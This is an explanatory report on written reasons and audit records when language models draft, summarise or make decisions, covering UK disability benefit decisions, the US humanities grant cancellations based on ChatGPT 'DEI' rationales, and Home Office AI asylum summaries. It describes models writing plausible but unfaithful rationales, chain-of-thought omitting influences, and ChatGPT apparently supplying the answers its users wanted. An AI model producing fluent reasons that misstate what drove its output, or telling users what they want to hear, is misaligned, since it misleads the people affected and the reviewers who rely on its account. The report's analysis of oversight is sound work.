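# Written reasons and audit records when AI makes or drafts the decision

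## What written reasons do in an audit regime

In an audit regime, an outsider checks an institution mainly by reading its records. Tribunals check benefit offices this way, auditors check companies, insurers check hospitals and accreditors check universities. The outsider rarely saw the decision being made, so they rely on an audit trail, the linked records that let a checker trace a result back to its source documents and approvals. A central document in many audit trails is the statement of reasons, in which the decision-maker explains the decision to the affected person or a reviewer.

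Until recently a person wrote that text. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write it in seconds. Organisations also use them to summarise the files that officials read, and sometimes to make the decision itself. The resulting documents can look much like the old ones. Whether an outsider can still check anything by reading them depends on what purposes written reasons served. A routine refusal of a disability benefit shows most of those purposes.

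### A refused claim and its paperwork

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit that helps people with the extra living costs of a long-term illness or disability. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it, and DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) describes how claims are handled. The claimant registers with basic personal details, then fills in a questionnaire on how the condition affects everyday activities such as preparing food, washing and moving around, and can attach medical evidence. A healthcare professional working for a contractor assesses the claimant and writes a report that recommends a score for each activity. A DWP case manager receives the report, the questionnaire and the evidence, and decides the claim. The benefit has two parts, daily living and mobility. A claimant needs eight points in a part to get its standard rate and twelve to get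 its enhanced rate, and gets no payment if both scores are below eight. For daily living, the standard rate is £76.70 a week and the enhanced rate is £114.60.

The decision letter gives the outcome, the score for each activity and instructions for disputing the decision. *Notice of a decision against which an appeal lies* (2015) requires the minister to give written notice of the decision and of the right to appeal. If the notice contains no statement of reasons, the claimant has a month to request one, and the department must supply it within 14 days or as soon as practicable afterwards.

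A claimant who disagrees with a decision first asks for a mandatory reconsideration, in which DWP looks at the whole case again. The department's staff guidance, *103 Mandatory Reconsiderations V13.0*, lets the claimant ask without giving evidence or saying what was wrong. Staff can change the decision if they reach a different conclusion about the facts, or if the first official misread the facts or the law. Whether or not the decision changes, the claimant receives a notice that gives them the right to appeal to an independent tribunal.

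A tribunal may open the file years after the decision. In one case published by The National Archives, DWP refused a woman's claim in November 2017 and the tribunal heard her appeal on 30 December 2021. It allowed the appeal in a short notice the same day and gave its full reasons later. After four years, a tribunal would struggle to reconstruct the decision without the papers.

DWP also checks PIP paperwork when no claimant has complained. An audit team grades a random sample of the assessors' reports. Separately, the department re-examines a sample of awards to estimate how much it pays out wrongly. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), its officers reviewed 1,384 PIP claims for the 2025-26 financial year, about 0.04% of recipients. They checked the case papers and computer records for mistakes by officials and then, in most cases, interviewed the claimant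 by telephone. This is close to re-performance, which means repeating a decision or calculation from the source records to see whether the result is the same. The department uses the estimates in its accounts, and the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) explains how it derives them.

That last check misses refused claims, because DWP draws the sample only from claims in payment. An official may happen to re-examine a wrong award and find the error, but a wrong refusal comes to light mostly when the claimant disputes it. The claimant has to work out from the letter whether there is anything to dispute.

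### What the reasons are for

Writing reasons can affect a decision before anyone else reads them. In *Vavilov*, a 2019 citizenship case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that drafting reasons pushes officials to examine their own thinking more carefully, and borrowed the phrase "discipline of reasons" to describe this effect. The court cited earlier judgments and a judge's book, but no experiments. Still, the mechanism is easy to see in a PIP report. An assessor who has a general impression that the claimant is coping must still choose a level of ability for each activity and justify the choice, and may revise that impression in the process.

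For claimants, reasons are the starting point for recourse, meaning what they can change or challenge to get a different outcome. DWP's researchers interviewed 37 claimants. One, whose claim had failed, remembered a remark in the letter about not taking many medications for blood pressure, and thought it made no sense. A claimant could answer such a remark, perhaps with a fuller list of prescriptions or by arguing that a count of medicines is a poor guide to daily life, though this one did not ask for a reconsideration. Other claimants complained that the letters included too little of what they had told the assessor, so they disagreed with a score but could not see where it had come from.

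A reviewer uses the reasons to test the decision without remaking it. Under *Vavilov*, a court begins with the official's reasons and asks whether the chain of analysis holds together and fits the facts and the law, not what the court would have decided itself. It can strike down a defensible result if the official did not actually justify it, since "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". The court pointed to an earlier airline case in which the outcome may have been reasonable but the decision was struck down because the reasoning was not.

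PIP auditors apply a similar test on a much larger scale. DWP's *PIP accessibility guide part 3 health professional performance* requires them to grade the written justification as well as the score. If the justification supports the score without fully explaining it, the report passes and the assessor gets feedback. If it fails to support the score, someone must amend the report. If it points towards a different award, the report is unacceptable. Contractors must reach an acceptable grade on at least 97% of the sample.

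Appeal outcomes do not measure the quality of written reasons. Claimants won 67% of the PIP appeals that tribunals decided at a hearing between April and June 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). But few refusals reach a hearing. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026) reports that tribunals overturned 3% of initial decisions at a hearing, and that the department conceded before the hearing in 19% of the appeals lodged. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary questions, notes that claimants may bring new evidence to the hearing, including their own testimony. So when a tribunal overturns a decision, the original official may still have reasoned soundly from the limited evidence available.

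Reasons also commit an institution to treating like cases alike. If DWP gives one claimant four points because of a stated walking distance, the next claimant who manages the same distance can ask for the same four. If the decision says only "refused", later claimants have nothing to compare with their own case. An explicit aim of the PIP audits is that people whose conditions have the same functional effect should get the same outcome, whoever assesses them and wherever they live.

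Finally, reasons link a decision to a person. DWP keeps a database of approved assessors and can withdraw approval from anyone who no longer meets its standards. The contractor must then consider telling the assessor's professional body. When an audit leads to changes in a report, someone must justify, sign and date the changes.

That personal element matters to the meaning of "accountability". Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and defend its conduct to another, which he calls the forum. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the party giving the account may face good or bad consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. It need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman who can only expose a failure still counts if a parliament can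 then put pressure on the minister. Bovens does insist that consequences be possible, because otherwise the institution is only providing information. Publication alone also falls short, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise what an institution publishes.

### What the arrangement took for granted

Reading the papers was a reasonable way to check a decision as long as three conditions held. The person who made the decision also wrote the reasons, or worked closely with the person who did. Writing took effort, so a specific, detailed justification was some evidence that its author had spent time on the file. And the author could face questions and lose something if the answers were poor.

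Even before AI, the person who decided a Personal Independence Payment (PIP) claim did not write most of the reasons. The assessor writes most of the justification, and the case manager decides from the assessor's report and the evidence. Adoption means taking another person's text as one's own, usually by signing it. Rubber-stamping is adoption without examining the matter decided. A case manager who approves every recommended score without reading the report is rubber-stamping, even if no computer is involved. This division of labour was tolerable because a qualified person was responsible for the text, someone who had assessed the claimant and whose approval the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could withdraw.

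The questioning was also often less thorough than the ideal. In a March 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister said that DWP sends no presenting officers, the staff who put its case, to hearings of the Upper Tribunal, which takes appeals from the First-tier Tribunal. The minister said it would cost too much to work out how often they attend first-tier hearings.

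Records written by people can also be false. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some respondents described coworkers adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them. People can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) recalls psychological research in which experimenters covertly switched the outcome of a choice and participants still gave convincing reasons for it. Machine-written reasons should therefore be compared with these imperfect human records, not with those of an official who always knows and reports their own mind.

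### How a decision came about and why it is justified

Suppose a case manager is behind on the day's work, accepts the assessor's recommended score and never opens the letter from the claimant's doctor. The reasons given in the refusal letter are that the claimant can walk a certain distance and that the rules attach a certain score to that distance. Brandes, drawing on work in law and computer science, distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision was made, from a justification, which offers reasons for accepting it. The justification in the refusal letter might be perfectly good, and the doctor's letter might have changed nothing. But a claimant who knew that the case manager hadn't opened the doctor's letter would have a complaint, and the refusal letter gives no hint of it.

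Courts distrust reasons given after a decision. Such reasons are a post hoc rationalisation if they were not the grounds on which the official made the decision. In the United States, as Brandes recounts, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that judges review an agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked at the time. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. Brandes adds that a record written afterwards may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation.

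Computer scientists who study explanations of AI systems make a related distinction between faithful explanations, which correctly report the factors that caused the output, and plausible ones, which convince a reader whether or not they are faithful. "Rationale" is the neutral word for any text that offers reasons, whether or not those reasons produced the decision. An auditor who asks whether a written justification supports a score is testing whether the text is consistent with the file, so an invented justification that fits the evidence passes. DWP's contractors must also observe assessors at work, which is a different kind of safeguard because an observer can notice that an assessor never asked about something the report later describes.

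### What a language model writes

A large language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by training it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to favour responses that people rate as helpful or that turn out to be correct. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

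Suppose an official gives an AI model a Personal Independence Payment (PIP) file and asks how many points the claimant should get for moving around. The model answers "four" and gives no reasons.

Many models first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain-of-thought, such as noting that the claimant reports pain after a short walk and that the doctor's letter mentions a walking stick. Each word becomes input for the words that follow, so the steps can influence the answer, and Wang notes that prompting for them can improve performance on reasoning tasks. But the model also uses the whole file and the official's instructions to calculate the score of "four", and nothing ensures that the written steps mention everything that influenced it. A leading phrase in the official's question could change the score without appearing in the chain-of-thought, and experiments have found models omitting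 influences of this kind.

Later the official asks the model why it chose four, or tells it to draft the refusal letter. The rationale is a third text, which the model again generates word by word, but now the score is part of the input and the model generates reasons that fit it. If the official had typed "zero" instead of "four", the model could well have defended zero just as fluently. The rationale may still be faithful, but its fluency is not evidence either way. Nor is its agreement with the chain-of-thought, which the model may be paraphrasing.

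### Who decides, who reads and who writes

AI can enter a decision like the PIP refusal at different points, and the damage to the written reasons depends on where.

When AI drafts the reasons, an official makes the decision and a model writes the letter. The model has access to the official's grounds only if the official types them in. If the official provides a full note, the model does little more than write it up. But when the instruction is only "refuse, four points", the model has to find its own grounds in the file, which the official then adopts. Wang's paper on models that account for human choices treats predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it as separate achievements that need separate evidence. By that standard, a letter drafted from the outcome alone can be credited only with giving a plausible rationale. The official also misses the chance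 to discover, while drafting, that the argument doesn't work.

When AI summarises the file, the official may still make the decision and write the reasons alone. But if the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, the official cannot weigh it, and even honest, careful reasons will not show that it is missing. To find the omission, a reviewer would have to read the source documents, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

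When AI decides, the system's output is the decision, and a person at most confirms it, so no official has reasons of their own to report. Explaining how the decision came about means explaining a computation. The letter must still give the claimant a justification, which typically comes from a template or a separate text-generation step. An auditor may be able to re-perform the decision if the organisation has kept the exact inputs and the version of the system that was used. Whoever signed the letter or put the system into use has to answer questions and face any sanctions, but may know very little about the case.

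One system can summarise the evidence, suggest a score and draft the letter before an official opens the file. The claimant receives a decision with some reasons and perhaps an official's name, but cannot tell from it how much of the work an official did.

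## The US humanities grants cancelled with reasons written by ChatGPT

When the papers do not show how much of the work an official did, a court may have to find out. American federal courts developed their rules for this when people wrote all the reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a judge tests an agency's reasons against the administrative record, the file of everything the decision-makers considered, and can set aside the decision as "arbitrary and capricious".

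### The American rules on reasons

The Supreme Court's rule that judges must review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had prevented a utility company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during the company's reorganisation. It relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, but the justices found that these did not support its order. The Commission's lawyers had a better argument, based on its experience of reorganisations, but the justices refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission had not used. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for new reasons, and won in 1947.

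The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must also examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its decision. The road safety agency had withdrawn a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected manufacturers to fit mostly belts that people could detach and leave unused. That might have been a reason to distrust the belts, but the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags.

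In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court confirmed the bar on adding new grounds. The department had ended a programme that protected people from deportation if they had arrived in the country as children. In a 2017 memorandum, it briefly argued that the programme was unlawful. In 2018, after a judge found that explanation inadequate, a new secretary issued a second memorandum with further policy reasons. The Court disregarded the reasons that had no basis in the first memorandum. The department had to make a new decision if it wanted to rely on them.

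The rule in *Chenery* and *Regents* depends largely on when an agency gave its reasons. Timing was a useful test when reasons took effort to write, but a language model can produce a thousand of them in time for the decision. Courts can also reject a timely explanation as contrived, though they seldom do. The Supreme Court did so in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), when the evidence showed that the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived.

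### From a staff spreadsheet to 1,400 termination notices

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum projects. Panels of experts assess applications, staff make recommendations, a national council reviews them, and the agency's chair makes the award. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of terminated grants, and his examples involved recipients who had not complied with the terms.

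Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued over the cancellations. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York ruled for them on 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She reconstructed the events of spring 2025 from emails, spreadsheets and depositions (sworn pre-trial interviews by lawyers).

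In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 but did not cancel any at this stage. In a spreadsheet, they rated each grant's connection to those subjects as low, medium, high or "N/A" (not applicable).

On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met NEH's leaders. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The next day Wolfson sent them the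 staff spreadsheet.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He entered the short project descriptions into ChatGPT with a standard prompt. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. When questioned by a lawyer, Cavanaugh said that he and Fox had not reviewed the grant applications or other outside sources.

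One of the projects was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", restated the description and added "#DEI". It did not explain how the project related to diversity, equity or inclusion, and its answer was well over 120 characters long. ChatGPT also answered "Yes" for the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York, giving the reason that the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period. It gave the same answer for a plan to digitise old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, with the reason that this would share cultural heritage.

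Fox copied the answers into lists that also contained the staff's ratings. One column was for whether the grant was DEI, and another was headed "DEI Rationale". He sent the lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, but nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales.

After reading some of the rationales, McDonald wrote to Fox on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. The written reasons had served part of their purpose by letting a knowledgeable reader challenge them. But McDonald conceded in the same email that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. On 31 March, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no such pressure from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things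 up.

Between 1 and 3 April, DOGE sent notices terminating more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. It spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

### What the rationales were for

Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to put "[o]n the road to termination", and that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. The staff, who knew the programme, had found no connection. ChatGPT produced one before anyone at DOGE had considered what the project was. Its output gave a reason for cancelling the grant, but it did not record any deliberation because none had taken place.

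Following the prompt's format, ChatGPT wrote "Yes." before the explanation, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer unless Fox was using a version that first works through hidden intermediate steps. The opinion does not name the version. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. This is plausible, but she cited no test of the same descriptions with a neutral prompt, and ChatGPT answered "No" for some projects.

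DOGE could still cancel a grant that received a "No". It marked 1,057 grants as DEI and cancelled several hundred others without that mark. McMahon found that it cancelled the unmarked grants because the Biden administration had awarded them. Jordan Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, treats ChatGPT's outputs as the basis for all the terminations, which overstates their role.

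For the grants that DOGE did mark, the rationales existed before the termination, and McMahon found that DOGE cancelled those grants because of the DEI label. The rationales were therefore not quite post hoc rationalisations, and the rule in *Regents* would not have excluded them. A court would have to object to the criterion itself, or to the fact that nobody had examined the projects.

Grant holders did not see the reasons ChatGPT had written. In one version of the notice, DOGE told them that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that it materially failed to comply with its terms, and that NEH was redirecting money to further the President's agenda. The notice did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken the terms, but a recipient who believed the notice might have spent weeks gathering proof of compliance. The notice ended with McDonald's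 typed signature, but Fox had drafted the notices, DOGE staff had added the signature, and the emails came from an address outside NEH.

### How the prompts reached the court

The government first produced an administrative record of 27 documents, all from NEH. None showed who had selected the grants, what criteria they had used or what they had read. On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete because it had to include everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. She could not apply the *State Farm* test, or tell original reasons from later ones, without a record of the basis for the decision.

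According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a running summary of one of the two joined lawsuits, the ruling covered material from NEH, DOGE and other agencies, including a shared spreadsheet that officials at several agencies could edit. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 but withheld 96 as privileged, and in February McMahon ordered it to hand those over. The new material contained the first evidence that keyword searches and ChatGPT had been used.

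Under this approach, prompts and outputs belong in the administrative record, just as a memo or a consultant's report would, if the people who made the decision used them. This precedent is useful to anyone challenging an agency's use of AI, although another trial judge need not follow it. Its practical limit is that McMahon ordered the government to disclose what it had, but did not require agencies to save every exchange with a chatbot. The exchanges in this case survived in Fox's spreadsheets.

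Other conversations were lost. The three officials had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, McDonald testified to setting messages to disappear after "a matter of days". McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but refused the scholarly associations' request for sanctions, because the associations had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case.

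### Whose classifications they were

The government's lawyers argued that any viewpoint-based classification came from ChatGPT. They said Fox had only used it to look at the descriptions, "bring out the context" and inform the rationale. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". The lawyers' argument might have some force for an official who read ChatGPT's suggestion, checked it against the application and reached an independent view.

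McMahon found no evidence of anything like that. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test. Fox copied the rationales word for word into the lists, and the government could not identify any case in which he had read one, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Fox said, when asked, that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race. McMahon compared the defence to that of lawyers who file briefs with invented citations and blame the chatbot. She held that AI-generated classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" when the government adopts them in its official actions.

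DOGE had rubber-stamped ChatGPT's text, which weakened its position because there was no sign of human judgment between the output and the decision. Fox's testimony tied the decision even more closely to ChatGPT's reasoning. One cancelled grant would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black people during Reconstruction, after the American Civil War. ChatGPT's rationale was that the event had significantly affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed under oath that this made the film DEI, and explained, "It's focused on a singular race."

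The principle is easiest to apply when officials copy a chatbot's answer into the decision, as they did here. It is harder to apply when an official reads the answer, puts it aside and later writes something similar. McMahon did not have to decide how much the answer would have to influence that official before it became the government's own.

### What the judge decided

McMahon granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in real dispute. She ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message, but NEH grants support the speech of private scholars and institutions. The government cancelled some grants because it associated them with DEI, which was viewpoint discrimination, and others because it associated them with the Biden administration, which was discrimination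 by political association.

The government replied that it has no duty to subsidise every kind of speech, and cited cases in which the Supreme Court had upheld limits on public funding. McMahon held that those cases were different because Congress had set the limits. Congress had set no such limit for NEH, and had told it to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities.

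McMahon also found that the terminations breached the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee, because DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to choose which grants to cancel. Courts demand an especially strong justification for most such distinctions, and the government barely attempted one. She added that the terminations would fail even the most lenient test, since a project is not wasteful merely because it concerns Black or Jewish people.

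The remaining ground was lack of legal authority. Congress had given power over NEH's funding to its chair, not to DOGE. The government pointed out that McDonald had signed the notices and claimed to have been the final decision-maker. McMahon called the name on the notices a "fig leaf". McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others, and he had told Fox in writing that the decision was DOGE's. Signing the notices did not make it NEH's decision. Because the problem was who had decided, McMahon did not need to say how carefully an official must read a file before signing. Asylum and benefit cases raise that question more directly.

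McMahon left the arbitrary-and-capricious claim undecided. In 2025 the Supreme Court had issued emergency orders suggesting that many Administrative Procedure Act challenges to grant cancellations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract and other money claims against the government. The Authors Guild's side accepted that those orders appeared to bar its claim in her court. Since the other grounds already gave the plaintiffs the same relief, she chose to wait for a full Supreme Court decision.

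So the ruling does not settle whether one sentence from ChatGPT can be a satisfactory explanation under *State Farm*. McMahon criticised these sentences for their "utter lack of reasoning", but she did not forbid agencies to draft reasons with AI. She also did not need to decide whether generated text can count as reasons at all, which scholars dispute. The constitutional violations would have been the same if Fox had typed the rationales himself, and DOGE would still have had no authority to cancel a grant if ChatGPT had written excellent ones.

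### What the prompts revealed

McMahon's rulings show the effect of the new evidence. In July 2025, before the government disclosed the use of ChatGPT or the details of DOGE's role, she found that the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech but was not yet persuaded that DOGE had acted without authority. After the disclosures, she ruled for the plaintiffs on both points. By then, the plaintiffs had also added the equal protection claims, using the search terms and ChatGPT's rationales as evidence.

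Two projects about veterans show why the rationales were damaging. One planned discussions about Chinese American veterans from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the project would recognise these veterans' contributions. The other offered war literature to veterans, serving soldiers and the public in West Texas, and ChatGPT answered "No" because it focused on veterans. McMahon concluded that race explained the different answers.

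Ascher calls this kind of evidence a "smoking gun" that is extremely rare in constitutional cases. Officials who discriminate seldom write it down, and lawyers usually must infer motive from patterns and timing. Here the prompt stated the criterion, and ChatGPT applied it to each grant in blunt language. A more careful text might have resembled the termination notice, whose language about priorities and compliance revealed nothing about race or religion. A judge who had only the notice would have had much less evidence.

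There was also evidence of motive besides the prompts. Fox wrote the list of search terms himself, and it was just as blunt. He and Cavanaugh also answered questions under oath about their choices. Without that testimony, the government could more easily have argued that the rationales reflected ChatGPT's associations rather than DOGE's aims.

McMahon also read more into the rationales than they can reliably show. She concluded from them that in hundreds of cases ChatGPT had classified a grant solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait, but the explanations may be plausible without giving the actual reason. The veterans projects are a better test because two answers can be compared, though those projects differed in more than race. This hardly mattered to the legal result, since DOGE had adopted the explanations whatever had caused them, but it would matter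 a great deal to an auditor trying to find out why a system keeps rejecting certain applicants.

Future cases may leave less evidence. Fox asked a crude question and kept the answers. A more cautious official could decide which grants to cancel, ask a model for neutral reasons and save only the finished text. The request to the model would then be the most revealing document, but a court could see it only if someone had kept it.

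### The appeal

McMahon declared the terminations unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The government also had to withdraw the notices and tell every affected recipient about the ruling. She did not order immediate payment, because a claim for money might belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. On 5 August, McMahon ordered 2.5% of the grant money to be withheld for possible legal fees. The plaintiffs had asked for 15%, but she noted that withholding money left less for the work NEH had approved. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. According to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), the appeal court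 scheduled argument in that appeal for 29 May.

On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal in a related case over grants to University of California researchers, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). NEH and the National Science Foundation had cut those grants as DEI-related. The refusal leaves in place a ruling by the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which McMahon had cited, that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment. This helps the plaintiffs on free speech, but the refusal does not endorse the ruling, and the Second Circuit does not have to follow it.

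## Asylum files summarised and benefit rulings drafted for an official to sign

Testimony from the officials who cancelled the humanities grants proved that they had not read the applications. British asylum decisions are harder to judge, because a caseworker is supposed to read the whole file and write the decision but may start from a language model's summary. Nevada's unemployment office planned to go further and have a model draft the ruling for an official to sign.

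### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, interviews asylum claimants about what happened to them and what they fear if they return. A caseworker weighs the claimant's answers against information about their country and grants or refuses the claim. The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), and the department wanted to cut the time caseworkers spend on it.

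Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript into a short summary. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, lets caseworkers type a question, then finds and summarises relevant parts of the department's notes on conditions in each country. Caseworkers must still open the full note. In the pilot, the interview summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to limit technical complexity. A caseworker who doubted a sentence therefore had to search for its source.

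Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. *An inspection of asylum casework* by John Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that every asylum unit had policy search by July 2025. Alex Norris (2026), then asylum minister, told Parliament in *Asylum* that the interview tool had become operational on 27 April 2026.

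### The pilot

The Home Office tested AI summaries of asylum interviews in two asylum units in 2024, in two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers used the summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15 more. They logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Caseworkers with a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. In a separate pilot, policy search saved 37 minutes per case. The caseworkers recorded these times themselves, and the department chose the units because they were available.

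Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the department knows whether these failures were concentrated in particular nationalities, languages or complicated cases.

The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. But specialists had approved every summary that caseworkers saw in this comparison. The result is therefore weak evidence about the present arrangement, in which specialists check only a small sample of summaries.

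In a survey after the first phase, about six of the 26 caseworkers who responded (23%) were not fully confident in the information in the approved summaries. While 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. If so, the specialists had let many errors through, though some may have been trivial.

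The Home Office recommended fixing the limitations before a full rollout and evaluating the tools again afterwards. In April 2026, when an MP asked about accuracy, Norris answered with the 2024 pilot figures, a week before the interview tool went live.

### Checks since the launch

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), quoting the department's replies to freedom of information requests, reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries after the launch. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%. The published figures do not account for the other 19. Summaries that fail, or that a reviewer flags, go to a second review. Specialists re-examined 56 and failed 30.

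In September 2026 the Home Office explained that a summary "failed" if specialists considered it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scored it 2 or below for factual consistency. Their form has three other criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. A low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A reviewer who noticed a serious omission might still mark the summary as not useful, so the 45 may include some omissions. But a summary that leaves out the central event of the claim can pass if it is otherwise accurate and helpful.

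Open Rights Group counts 22% of the 203 summaries as failing the first review and 15% of the 203 as failing the second. It calls these rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The comparison is unreliable because the specialists removed summaries with missing information in the pilot, but missing information is not enough to fail a summary now. Neither Illingworth nor Open Rights Group reports how the specialists chose the 203. The true failure rate at the first review is probably between 16% and 28% if they chose at random, but 22% is too high if they concentrated on summaries that had already caused concern.

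The group's claim that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries from April to July is also an estimate. It divides the 203 summaries checked by about 70,000 cases, a figure based on a monthly average of 17,515. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, but 70,000 looks high because the tool was live for only about three of those months, and Tuckett put the total number of people awaiting a first decision at about 58,500 in October 2025. The true share is probably larger, but even if the tool produced only 10,000 summaries, it would be 2%.

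Other checks are limited. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Norris said in April 2026 that specialist testing of policy search was continuing, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that it had stopped. The department plans no independent audit.

### The Home Office's case

The department says in its defence that the summary only helps caseworkers find their way around a file. Norris told Parliament that they must still read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the department will publish updated evaluations. Caseworkers in the pilot said the summary refreshed their memory of a case, and none of those interviewed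 felt that it had influenced a decision.

Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster without skipping any of it. But a third is a lot to save just by knowing the outline, and the Home Office measured the time people took but not how much of the transcript they read. The caseworkers' assurances don't settle the matter either, since someone who relied on a summary would not know what it had left out.

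The department's better argument is that caseworkers also miss things without AI. Tuckett calculated that only 54% of decisions in the main asylum units were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, before the summaries were in general use. The Home Office put the figure at 62%. Tuckett's inspectors found poor recording and assessment of relevant facts in the files. A summary might remind a caseworker of a forgotten passage, but it might also lead them to miss one. The pilot did not show which happens more often, because it did not compare what caseworkers overlook with and without unscreened summaries.

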